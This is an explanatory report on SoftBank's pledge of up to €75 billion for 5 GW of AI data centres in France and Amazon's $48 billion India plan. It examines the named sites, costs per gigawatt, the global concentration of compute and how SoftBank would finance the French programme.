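# SoftBank's €75 billion data-centre pledge to France and Amazon's $48 billion pledge to India (2026)

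## What are AI data centres, and why do governments compete for them?

On 30 May 2026 the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced that it would build and run 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France, at a cost of up to €75 billion. The first three sites, in the northern region of Hauts-de-France, are due by 2031. SoftBank timed the announcement for Choose France, the yearly summit at which the French president hosts foreign companies and announces their investments (SoftBank Group, 2026). On 25 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi. Amazon then added $13 billion to an earlier plan for India, raising its intended spending there to $48 billion between 2026 and 2030. The new money will expand data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, but much of the $48 billion is unrelated to AI. Jassy said a little over $21 billion was for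 AI and cloud infrastructure (Reuters, 2026). Both sums are pledges, or public statements of intended investment, which may not be backed by contracts.

### What is inside, and why the size is in gigawatts

An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised chips, with the power supply and cooling they need, where companies train AI models and run them for users. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does them in sequence. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results over very fast cables, so the whole building works as one computer. A rack of GPUs draws at least three times the power of a rack of ordinary processors, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Air can't carry away the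 heat this produces, so operators pipe liquid through the racks instead. A company therefore can't install AI chips in a ten-year-old data centre without upgrading its power supply and cooling.

AI data centres provide what the industry calls "compute", the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Demand for it has grown very fast. The compute used for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper on the largest AI computing clusters.

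Developers state the size of a site in gigawatts (GW), a measure of electrical power; one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). A count of chips would go out of date with each new generation, since leading chips now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. Power is a more stable measure, and electricity is often harder to get than chips. Operators run their sites day and night, as close to full capacity as they can, and a single new site can need a gigawatt continuously, according to *The AI Power Surge*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

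*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025, or a little over 200 MW. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run nearly half a million such chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of 29.6 GW at the end of 2025. SoftBank's 5 GW would be about a sixth of that. But the world total had more than doubled in a year, from 13.5 GW, so the French sites will be a much smaller fraction of the capacity that exists in 2031.

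Of those 29.6 GW, chips accounted for only 11.8 GW; cooling, networking and other equipment took up the rest. A figure in gigawatts can refer to the whole site or to the computing equipment alone, and the same figure implies quite different amounts of compute in each case. SoftBank's announcement does not specify which its figure covers.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The largest owners are the hyperscalers, companies that rent out cloud computing on a very large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter.

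Most frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the chips they train on, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, which records ownership, does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier developers.

Amazon is a hyperscaler, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), will rent the Indian capacity to start-ups, large firms and government bodies. SoftBank, by contrast, would develop and operate its French sites for others. It lists AI companies, cloud providers, public institutions and researchers as likely users, but names no specific customers. Statistics on "national" compute need some care because a data centre can be owned by a company from another country, as when an American company, AWS, owns one in Mumbai.

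### What a government hopes to gain

Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, welcomed SoftBank's plan for its jobs, for stronger digital infrastructure and for its contribution to digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to control the computing, data and software it depends on. French and Indian ministers can also point to the size of the investments.

Only part of that money stays in the host country. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, including France and India. IT equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost, and its price is similar worldwide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips. The local economy mostly gets the construction, the electrical work and the sale of power, plus whatever else a government can negotiate, which in SoftBank's case includes two factories in Dunkirk.

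Neither company says how many permanent jobs there will be inside its data centres, the figure a town council would need to judge what it is getting. SoftBank expects "thousands" of skilled jobs, but these include construction, energy, robotics and manufacturing as well as running the sites. Amazon's promise to support 3.8 million jobs in India covers all its business there, including warehouses and deliveries.

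Similarly, a government may give away part of the tax revenue it would gain in order to win the project. In the Carnegie model, typical US state tax incentives are worth $338 million over the life of a 100 MW site, compared with a total project value of roughly $10 billion.

Governments also want computing capacity at home so that their agencies, researchers and firms can keep working through export controls or a diplomatic dispute, and so that they rely less on foreign providers and foreign courts, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the policy debate. Export controls are a realistic concern, since by June 2026 the Trump administration had placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, a Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026), quotes the policy researcher Andrea Renda as saying that the other members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and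 upset". However, because those controls applied to models, a data centre near Dunkirk would not by itself have given French users a model that the US government withheld.

A government that can shorten its approvals also gains bargaining power, because companies will pay to avoid delays. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site about $543 million in lifetime value, more than the $441 million it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Such a site can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and every month of waiting postpones that income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against subsidies, and suggest reserving fast-track reviews for projects that bring clean energy, pay for grid improvements or make tax commitments. They stress that the model rests on many contestable assumptions and that its trends are more reliable than its exact figures.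 They also claim that the countries hosting data centres will shape who controls AI, but this seems to apply more to a country that also owns chips or builds models than to one that only provides land and power.

### How concentrated compute is

Osmonbekov also wrote that the United States and China control 90% of global computing power, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The Index's sections on compute, data centres and AI sovereignty do not contain this figure. They break down the world's capacity by chip designer, with Nvidia at over 60%, and compare countries by number of data centres, with 5,427 in the United States in 2025, 449 in China, 322 in France and 153 in India. These counts would rank China behind Britain, but Stanford HAI warns that they ignore the size of each data centre.

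The 90% figure more likely comes from an older estimate by Epoch AI, whose data the Index uses heavily. Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU-cluster performance and China had 15%, which adds up to about 90%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China publishes so little about its systems.

Epoch has since tried another method, tracking chips through customs records and data on domestic production. By this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*, as of October 2026). The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has a larger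 share of the chips by number, about 18%, but its chips are weaker.

Smuggling makes the total somewhat uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about 4% of world capacity at the time. If the customs count missed all of them, the combined US and Chinese share would be around 86%. Only the top of Epoch's very wide range (1.6 million) would raise it to 90%, so "over four-fifths" is the safer phrase. The combined figure also doesn't show that the United States has about seven times China's share.

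The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing capacity than one American site, the cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that about 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, were equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. With capacity this concentrated, attracting a single site can change a country's position, which partly explains why presidents and prime ministers take a personal interest.

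### From a pledge to running chips

Announcing a data centre costs a company very little, and SoftBank's announcement ends with the usual notice that results may differ materially from its forward-looking statements. The company must then complete a number of steps before it has a working data centre. Several of them can happen in parallel or in a different order from the one below.

| Step | What happens | Does it bind the company? |
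|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company names a sum, a size and a date | No |
| Land | A landowner chooses a developer, then the two sign a lease or sale | Only the signed lease or sale does |
| Grid connection | The developer applies for power and the grid operator reserves it | An application does not; a signed agreement usually costs money to leave |
| Permits | Public authorities approve the plans | No: a permit allows building and does not compel it |
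| Financing | Lenders and shareholders commit funds | Yes, usually with conditions attached |
| Customer contract | A user agrees to rent capacity, often for years | Yes, often with a way out if the site is late |
| Construction | Contractors build the halls, substations and cooling | Yes, and the company cannot easily recover what it has spent |
| Chips | The company orders and installs them | Firm orders do, and they are the largest cost |
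| Power-on | The chips start work | The company has delivered this part of its pledge |

The wording of an announcement often shows how far along a project is. At Bouchain, the site of a former power station, the state-owned electricity producer EDF made SoftBank its "preferred bidder" for a 400 MW data centre under a construction lease, according to the trade site webhosting.today (2026). A preferred bidder has won a competition but still has to settle terms. At Bosquel, SoftBank Group and its partner Sesterce have gone through a selection process for a 1 GW campus. This step, like the one at Bouchain, concerns land. The sites beyond the first three have not yet been named, so that part of the pledge, worth €30 billion, is still at the stage shown in the first row of the table.

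The two companies differ in how they find customers and financing. A hyperscaler can often pay for a site out of its own cash flow and rent capacity to many clients. A developer without a cloud business of that size usually has to show lenders a large tenant first. A delay can then postpone income while interest builds up, and lenders may renegotiate or withdraw.

The chips normally arrive near the end of construction, so that a company doesn't pay for hardware it can't yet use. A project can therefore have land, permits and a building under way while most of the money remains unspent, so a ground-breaking ceremony is only limited evidence that the company will spend the full amount it pledged.

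Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that it takes about 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and two to three years in most of the countries they studied, with wide uncertainty around each figure. They contrast the Abilene site in Texas, which received its first chips in June 2025, with the European Commission's programme of large AI computing sites, which received 76 non-binding "expressions of interest" that same month. A year later, nobody had begun building under the European programme.

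Projects also stop partway. The Next Web's *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race* reports that OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data centre in April 2026, citing electricity prices about four times the American level and unsettled copyright rules. Most of the £31 billion in British technology pledges that accompanied the project has not materialised.

Outsiders can check some steps better than others. Epoch AI follows large American sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and can tell fairly well when construction began and when power arrived. For loans and customer contracts, the public depends on what the companies and their partners choose to publish.

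## What has SoftBank pledged to build in France?

SoftBank Group set out its plan in two press releases on 30 May 2026, one covering all of France and one covering the site at Bosquel. In the main release, it announced a "commitment to develop and operate" 5 GW of AI data centres at a cost of "up to" €75 billion. Read strictly, "up to" applies only to the cost, so SoftBank could spend less than €75 billion and still meet its commitment, provided it built all 5 GW.

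SoftBank was most specific about the first phase, in which it plans to spend €45 billion on 3.1 GW of capacity at three named places in Hauts-de-France by 2031. It gave no deadline for the other 1.9 GW and said only that it would develop "additional sites across France". SoftBank also counted only the first phase towards the Choose France summit. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, said on 1 June that the summit's total included SoftBank's €45 billion, and that the rest could arrive in the years to come. The Wall Street Journal's headline used the first-phase figure, converted to $52 billion, while La Tribune Dimanche, a French Sunday paper, gave prominence to the full €75 billion.

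The three sites in SoftBank's first phase would add nearly twice the AI data-centre capacity that France had at the end of 2024. Synergy Research put that capacity at around 1.6 GW, according to *SoftBank in France*, an article on the French trade site ActuIA.

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, said at the Élysée on 1 June that the company would not fund the whole investment itself. It would use project financing, in which lenders rely mainly on the future income of a particular site. His remarks are in a transcript of the event, *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026).

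SoftBank said it would develop the whole programme with SB Energy and unnamed "other strategic partners". SB Energy, an American company backed by SoftBank, built solar farms and battery storage before moving into data centres. SoftBank didn't say whether SB Energy would own part of the French sites, manage their construction or arrange their power.

### The three sites

| Site | Capacity | Land | Partner | Opening |
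|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loon-Plage (Dunkirk) | About 1.7 GW, by subtraction | Probably the port authority's | None named for the data centre | 2031 |
| Bosquel | 1 GW | A local authority ran the selection; owner unclear | Sesterce, as minority shareholder | 2028 |
| Bouchain | 0.4 GW | EDF's | EDF, as landlord | No date of its own; by 2031 |

La Tribune Dimanche reported the opening dates for Bosquel and Dunkirk, as cited in Reuters' *SoftBank to build up AI data centres in France with major investment* (2026). Two days later, Macron gave a faster timetable. He wanted work to start within months, all three sites to be finished between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2030, and full production by the end of 2030. This conflicts with the 2031 opening reported for Dunkirk. SoftBank's own wording, "by 2031", fits either date, so the later one is the safer guide to what the company has promised.

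The press reports also give inconsistent capacities. Reuters reported that Bosquel and Dunkirk would together provide more than 5 GW, whereas SoftBank put all three northern sites at 3.1 GW. Somebody probably attached the national total to the two places the newspaper had mentioned.

**Loon-Plage** is the largest of the three sites, but SoftBank has published the least about it and gave no capacity figure. The 1.7 GW in the table is what remains of the first phase's 3.1 GW after subtracting Bosquel and Bouchain, and is more than half of that phase.

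It is also unclear whether SoftBank had won the land there. In the main release, the head of the Port of Dunkirk and the mayor of Dunkirk welcomed "this major industrial project" and said it came alongside an "ongoing competitive tender process" for a data centre at the port's Western Harbour, much of which lies in the commune of Loon-Plage. They may have been referring to another company's data centre, or they may equally have meant that SoftBank's factories in the port were settled but its data centre was still out to tender. In that case, the biggest part of the first phase had not yet been awarded when SoftBank announced it.

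On 10 November, a one-line item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), reported that a 1.3 GW SoftBank project in France had obtained fast-track status, a legal designation that shortens planning procedures. The item did not name the site, and 1.3 GW does not match the planned capacity of any of the three sites. The project could be Bosquel only if that site's capacity had grown since May, or Loon-Plage only if its capacity had shrunk or SoftBank were building it in parts. It could also be one of the additional sites.

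**Bosquel** is a village in the Somme, between Paris and Lille. SoftBank holds a majority of the joint venture developing the site, and Sesterce holds the rest. They have not published their exact shares. Sesterce, founded in 2018, builds data centres and runs GPU clusters for companies that train or use AI models. It is the only named partner in the programme whose business includes operating the chips as well as the building.

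The local association of communes, the Communauté de communes Somme Sud-Ouest, had called for expressions of interest in the site, and state officials gave it technical advice on the candidates. SoftBank Group said the site was close enough to Paris, London, Brussels, Amsterdam and Frankfurt to serve customers there with little delay between a request and a reply. That delay matters much less for training a model than for answering users, so SoftBank seems to expect at least part of the campus to run finished models for European customers.

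SoftBank has also promised the area around Bosquel a community centre and a €10 million endowment fund to promote the use of AI in local businesses, schools and universities. The joint venture will finance the fund, which will be managed jointly with the region. At the first phase's average cost per gigawatt, a 1 GW campus would cost about €14.5 billion, so the fund is worth less than a thousandth of the project.

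Bosquel would have 400 permanent jobs, in operations, maintenance, energy systems and security. Reuters' *Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists about 8,600 construction jobs and 900 direct operating jobs for the whole first phase. If both permanent-job figures are right, Loon-Plage and Bouchain together would have about 500 permanent jobs, although they would have twice Bosquel's capacity. The three sites would have about one permanent job for every €50 million invested.

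**Bouchain**, near Valenciennes, is the smallest site and the best documented, because the landowner, EDF, published its own account. EDF opened a call for expressions of interest in the land, which lies in the communes of Bouchain and Mastaing, on 24 April 2026. About five weeks later, it announced it had chosen SoftBank as "Preferred Bidder No. 1" to design, build and operate a 400 MW data centre. EDF said it had assessed the project's technical, legal and financial robustness and its fit with the site and the local environment.

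The agreement will be a construction lease, a French contract lasting 18 to 99 years under which the tenant builds on someone else's land and the buildings normally pass to the landowner when the lease ends. EDF would keep the land under such a lease, although Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank to spend up to $87 billion on French AI data centers* described it as handing over the old power station for conversion. EDF may also sell SoftBank the electricity. In its call, EDF offered bidders power supply and help with the project from design to commissioning, but it has not announced a supply contract with SoftBank.

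SoftBank had signed very little at Bouchain when it pledged to build a 400 MW data centre there, and it had yet to carry out the studies that would show whether one can work on the site. EDF's timetable starts with a due diligence period for these technical, environmental and administrative studies. The two sides sign a preliminary lease during that period, and the final lease only once SoftBank has its permits.

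A 585 MW gas-fired plant still operates on the Bouchain site, next to a former 250 MW coal plant, according to Data Center Map's *SoftBank Bouchain*. The power lines are a large part of the site's appeal, since EDF picks former industrial sites that already have good access to the transmission network. But the data centre would draw considerably more power than the coal plant supplied, so SoftBank can't use the old plant's connection unchanged.

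Son said on 1 June that SoftBank had "already secured" sites for 3 GW, and Macron called the same 3 GW "du sûr et du ferme" (certain and firm). At Bouchain and Bosquel, however, SoftBank had only come first in a selection, which gave it no right to build.

### The factories at Dunkirk

The other industrial partner is Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. It and SoftBank plan two facilities at the port of Dunkirk. SoftBank would run one, making enclosures to house data-centre equipment. Schneider would run the other, assembling power modules, which are prefabricated units containing the electrical gear a data centre needs between the grid and the computer racks. Electricians normally assemble much of this gear on site. Assembling it in a factory lets a developer prepare the ground and the electrical system at the same time, and Schneider's chief executive, Olivier Blum,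 presented the modules as a way to build faster.

Macron said that SoftBank and Schneider had signed their partnership that morning at the Élysée, which puts it further along than the lease at Bouchain. However, the companies gave no cost, output, opening date or number of jobs for either factory. It's also unclear whether the €45 billion includes the factories. Macron mentioned them together with the 3 GW when he explained the sum, while SoftBank described them separately from the data centres.

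The factories may sell part of their output to other buyers. Schneider says it aims to create a manufacturing hub well placed for customers in London, Brussels and Amsterdam, according to *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026, Bloomberg). Selling to other buyers would make the factories less dependent on SoftBank's own building programme, and they could outlast it.

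French politicians have described the Dunkirk project as one about robots, which goes further than SoftBank's release. SoftBank promised to use robotics and automation to make enclosures and power modules, so the robots would be part of the production machinery. Macron spoke of France as a future leader in producing AI robots, and Son talked about building a factory for them in the country, but the 30 May pledge includes no such projects. Macron said that they had identified some but that he would not give details yet.

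### Does the last €30 billion depend on the first phase?

Son gave his fullest explanation of the plan in an interview that La Tribune Dimanche published on the day of the announcement. According to The Jakarta Post's *SoftBank vows to spend $87.5 billion on AI centers in France* (2026), he called the project the largest AI infrastructure investment in Europe, "75 billion euros in total", of which €45 billion would go to the north by 2031. He also said France's position as a producer and exporter of energy had been "absolutely decisive".

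ActuIA interpreted the interview more strictly, reporting that the €45 billion is a firm commitment but the remaining €30 billion is conditional on SoftBank first deploying the 3.1 GW. If this is right, work on the last 1.9 GW is unlikely to begin before about 2031.

The evidence for such a condition is thin. ActuIA places it directly after a quotation from Son, but the quotation itself gives only the two sums and the date. SoftBank's release has no condition of this kind. The ActuIA article is also careless elsewhere. It dates the announcement to 31 May, and it calls SoftBank's commitment nearly twice the size of all the other Choose France projects combined, although the €45 billion the government counted was slightly less than the total for the others.

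Son's and Macron's remarks on 1 June suggest a looser plan. Son said that SoftBank was already evaluating sites for another 3 GW, more than it needs to reach 5 GW, and Macron said that the two teams had identified possible locations that morning. SoftBank would have little reason to look for land in 2026 if it meant to wait until 2031. But neither man described the extra money as settled. Rose and Bridge reported for Reuters that Son said the investment could rise to €75 billion.

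The Élysée's French version of Macron's opening remarks makes the larger sum, €75 billion, sound more definite than it was. It refers to the €75 billion that Son has "débloqués", or released. Macron made those remarks in English, and the English transcript refers to the €75 billion that Son had "mentioned and expressed". Later, speaking in French, Macron called the €75 billion "souhaités", meaning hoped for.

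The last €30 billion probably depends on the commercial success of the first phase. SoftBank will find it easier to borrow for further construction if it fills its northern sites with paying customers, and it has set no deadline for continuing if it doesn't. An agreement with the French state may formally make the remaining investment conditional on reaching 3.1 GW, but only ActuIA has reported such a condition.

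### What €15 billion per gigawatt buys

The first phase works out at €14.5 billion per gigawatt (€45 billion for 3.1 GW), and the whole pledge at €15 billion (€75 billion for 5 GW). The remainder after the first phase comes to €15.8 billion per gigawatt, about 9% more than the first phase. SoftBank may have allowed for rising prices, or it may have rounded its totals.

These figures are too low to cover a data centre full of AI chips. The closest comparison is SoftBank's plan in Ohio, announced in March 2026, which Berthelot put at a potential $500 billion for 10 GW. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, or about €43 billion at the exchange rate of early June, nearly three times the French figure. The Ohio total includes about $33 billion for gas-fired power, without which the cost would be close to $47 billion per gigawatt. Because the Ohio figure is also a SoftBank pledge and not an independent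 estimate, other companies' projects in France are a useful further comparison.

| Project | Money | Capacity | € billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion | 700 MW | 7.1 |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | 10 |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | 14.5 |
| SoftBank, whole French pledge | Up to €75 billion | 5 GW | 15 |
| Nebius, Béthune | €8 billion | 240 MW | 33 |
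| SoftBank, Ohio | $500 billion | 10 GW | About 43 |

The differences follow from what each company sells. Data4, whose campus Telecompaper described in *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*, rents out buildings with power and cooling, and its customers bring their own computers. Verne is in much the same business. Nebius is a cloud company that rents out computing on chips it has installed itself, so its budget has to include the chips. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) put the total investment in the Béthune site at €8 billion. Nebius planned to open the site at the end of 2026.

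SoftBank's French figure is much closer to the landlords' than to Nebius's because it excludes computing equipment. Son confirmed at the Élysée that the €75 billion was for the data centres and that the sum would be far larger "if you include the chip and system". SoftBank did not mention this in its release.

In the transcript, Son puts the larger sum at close to $750 billion, which is hard to believe because it would mean $150 billion per gigawatt, three times the rate in Ohio. The same transcript gives Bouchain as "Dushant", so the transcription software may well have got a number wrong too. A total of $250 billion would match the Ohio rate exactly, though this is a guess at what Son said.

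The pledge therefore probably covers land, buildings, substations, backup power and cooling, but not the chips, the servers or most of the network that connects them. It is less clear why SoftBank would still pay up to twice as much per gigawatt as Data4. The liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment for AI chips may explain part of the difference, and SoftBank may be including the Dunkirk factories in the total. The companies may also be measuring gigawatts differently.

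Fully equipped, 3.1 GW would cost about €103 billion at Nebius's cost per gigawatt, or about €133 billion at the Ohio rate. Subtracting SoftBank's €45 billion leaves roughly €60 billion to €90 billion of equipment that somebody else will have to pay for. Nobody has publicly committed to paying this amount, which is more than the first phase itself.

The headline sums of different projects can't be ranked against each other. The French plan has half the capacity of the Ohio plan but about a sixth of the money. SoftBank's whole pledge is about nine times Nebius's in euros and about 21 times Nebius's in gigawatts. Capacity is the more informative number for SoftBank's French plan, and the one people can later use to check what the company has built.

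### Who will use it?

SoftBank named no tenant when it announced the plan. At the Élysée, Son said project financing would work "because we have hyperscalers as our customers", but he didn't name them or say whether any had agreed to rent space in France. He added that SoftBank was already doing this in the United States, so he was most likely describing his American business and expecting to repeat it.

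OpenAI was an obvious candidate to be a customer for the French sites because SoftBank owned about 11% of it at the time and was its partner in Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centres in the United States. But neither company had linked OpenAI to the sites. Berthelot suggested that projects like this one might help SoftBank earn money from AI beyond ChatGPT, which would require other customers. Sesterce could also fill part of Bosquel with its own GPU clusters, which it rents to businesses, AI developers and hyperscalers.

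The people involved have described the likely users differently. Sesterce's founders called Bosquel a flagship for "sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe". Son said that France could export intelligence as it now exports electricity, and Macron spoke of computing capacity for the whole world. If the tenants are hyperscalers, most will be American, and they will decide which models run in the buildings and for whom.

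SoftBank has promised the data halls, power supply and cooling for supercomputers. The computers themselves will probably arrive only after a tenant has signed a contract and ordered them. Local officials have tended to assume that the pledge includes the computers. The prefect of the Somme said his department would benefit from "a world-class supercomputer", and the regional investment agency, Nord France Invest (2026), told its readers to expect three.

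## Can SoftBank pay for it?

SoftBank needs about $52 billion for the first phase of its French plan. At the end of September 2026 it had ¥5.0 trillion (about $31 billion) in cash and other funds it could draw on quickly, and it had much larger plans in the United States. Son never said SoftBank would pay for everything. The plan depends on whether SoftBank can raise the first part of the money itself and whether lenders will then supply the rest.

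### How SoftBank raises money

SoftBank is mainly a holding company. Its quarterly profit depends more on the value of its shares in other companies, such as OpenAI and the British chip designer Arm, than on its own sales. To pay for data centres, it has to sell some of those shares or borrow.

SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to invest some of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press's *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

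SoftBank can also keep its shares and borrow against them. In a margin loan, the borrower pledges shares to the lender and must pledge more, or repay early, if their price falls too far. Lenders are comfortable with Arm's shares because they can sell them on a stock exchange, but they were less sure about OpenAI's, which had no market price. SoftBank scaled back a planned $10 billion loan against its OpenAI stake after some creditors hesitated, and discussed a target as low as $6 billion, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank is investing €75 billion to build 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France*. In August 2026 it borrowed $10 billion against OpenAI shares, so either lenders' doubts had eased or SoftBank paid them enough to accept the risk.

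That August loan appears in SoftBank's accounts for April to September 2026, summarised in the Japanese news report *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (日本時事新聞, 2026). SoftBank also issued bonds worth ¥4.07 trillion (about $26 billion) in those six months. Bondholders have no claim on a particular asset and rely on SoftBank's overall credit.

SoftBank used several of these methods together to pay for its latest investment in OpenAI. In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion, and in March it arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term money. It drew $30 billion of this in April and July and had repaid it all by 15 September. For the repayment it used, among other things:

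- $11.87 billion from a two-year loan, for which it had found around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026)
- $7.35 billion from a forward contract on all its Intel shares, under which it received cash at once for a sale that it will settle later
- $5 billion from a larger loan against its Arm shares.

SoftBank booked a ¥321.9 billion loss on the Intel contract as Intel's share price kept rising. The loss offset part of SoftBank's gain of more than ¥1 trillion on the shares themselves.

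Across the whole group, including its telecom business, SoftBank raised ¥17.2 trillion in six months and repaid ¥9.7 trillion. Banks and investors were clearly still willing to lend to it. But much of the new money replaced older loans, and a company that borrows this way is in trouble if it can't raise money for even a few months.

In project finance, which Son wants to use in France, the borrower is a separate company that owns a single site. If the project fails, the lenders can take over the site, but they usually can't claim SoftBank's other assets. They therefore care less about SoftBank's debts than about the tenant's finances and the length of its lease.

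### How little SoftBank might have to put in

SoftBank has not published a financing plan for France, so the figures below are a hypothetical example. In it, lenders provide most of the €45 billion, SoftBank provides half of the rest as equity, and its partners provide the other half.

| Share lent | Loans | Equity | SoftBank's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €36 billion | €9 billion | €4.5 billion |
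| 70% | €31.5 billion | €13.5 billion | €6.75 billion |
| 60% | €27 billion | €18 billion | €9 billion |

In the first row, SoftBank contributes a tenth of the headline sum, or about €0.9 billion a year if it spreads the payments over five years. It can afford that with $31 billion on hand.

The rent then has to cover the loan repayments. If the project companies repay €36 billion in equal instalments over 20 years at 6% interest, they owe about €3.1 billion a year. Lenders usually want income to exceed repayments by some margin. If they require 1.3 times the repayments, the sites have to earn about €4.1 billion a year after running costs, or roughly €110 a month for each kilowatt of capacity. If a little under a quarter of that income were lost because halls stood empty or opened late, the rest would only just cover the repayments.

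SoftBank would also be risking more than its €4.5 billion. Lenders commonly require a project's owners to cover any overspending until the buildings are finished. If the first phase cost 20% more than planned, the extra €9 billion would double the equity in the first row. The owners also pay for studies, grid applications and equipment deposits before any lender commits, and they lose that money if the project stops.

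Tenants may also have to borrow from some of the same banks to buy the chips, which the €45 billion does not cover.

### What else SoftBank has promised

| Commitment | Headline size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $64.6 billion | Fully paid by October 2026, for a stake of about 13% |
| Stargate (United States) | Up to $500 billion | Announced in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and MGX; one site partly running |
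| Ohio | $500 billion for 10 GW | Announced in March 2026; SoftBank has paid for some power equipment |
| SB Neo (United States) | 10 GW of compute to rent out | Due to start between April 2027 and March 2028 |
| France | Up to €75 billion for 5 GW | Announced in May 2026 |

OpenAI is the only one of these to which SoftBank itself has paid the full amount it committed. Paying the last $10 billion instalment on 1 October frees some capacity for other projects, but SoftBank would lose that capacity again if OpenAI asked for more money.

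The Stargate, Ohio and France plans add up to nearly $1.1 trillion. SoftBank's net asset value, meaning its shareholdings minus its net debt, was ¥59.8 trillion at the end of September, or about $376 billion. Even if it sold everything it owned, it could pay for only about a third of the three plans. Partners, lenders and tenants would have to provide most of the money in each case. That is why The Next Web said the question investors were watching most closely was whether SoftBank could fund all its AI ambitions at once.

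SoftBank and its telecom subsidiary said in July that they would set up SB Neo, a new kind of business for the group, to rent out AI computing resources and compete with CoreWeave and Nebius (Chiang, 2026, *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan*). Like those companies, SB Neo will have to pay for chips as well as buildings. It might later rent space in SoftBank's French data centres, but lenders would probably prefer an outside tenant whose finances don't depend on SoftBank's.

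Some of the costs in the table may overlap. SB Neo may install its computers at the Ohio site, in which case the two 10 GW figures would partly describe the same capacity.

### Debt and credit rating

SoftBank asks investors to judge its debt by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its net debt divided by the value of its shareholdings. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and never let it exceed 35%.

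| End of | Net asset value | LTV | Cash and liquid funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | ¥40.1 trillion | 17.0% | ¥3.5 trillion |
| June 2026 | ¥72.3 trillion | 13.0% | ¥2.3 trillion |
| September 2026 | ¥59.8 trillion | 15.9% | ¥5.0 trillion |

The cash figures exclude part of the group. Consolidated cash for the whole group was ¥5.36 trillion in March, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). The fall between March and June came from bond redemptions and new investments, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026).

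The September figures imply shareholdings of about ¥71 trillion and net debt of about ¥11.3 trillion ($71 billion), up from about ¥8.2 trillion in March. At those values, SoftBank could add roughly ¥6.5 trillion ($41 billion) of debt before its LTV reached 25%. If it borrowed nothing more, its LTV would reach 25% if its shareholdings lost 36% of their value. A fall of that size is plausible, since they lost about 14% between June and September.

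The LTV also leaves out some of what SoftBank owes. SoftBank Group (2026) subtracts asset-backed finance, such as loans against particular shares, from both its debt and the value of its shareholdings. Suppose a company has shares worth 100, ordinary debt of 10, and 20 borrowed against some of the shares. SoftBank's method gives 10 divided by 80, or 12.5%, whereas counting all the debt and shares gives 30%. The method is reasonable if those lenders can claim only the shares pledged to them. But it lets SoftBank borrow a great deal against its shares with little effect on the LTV, which is the number it asks investors to watch.

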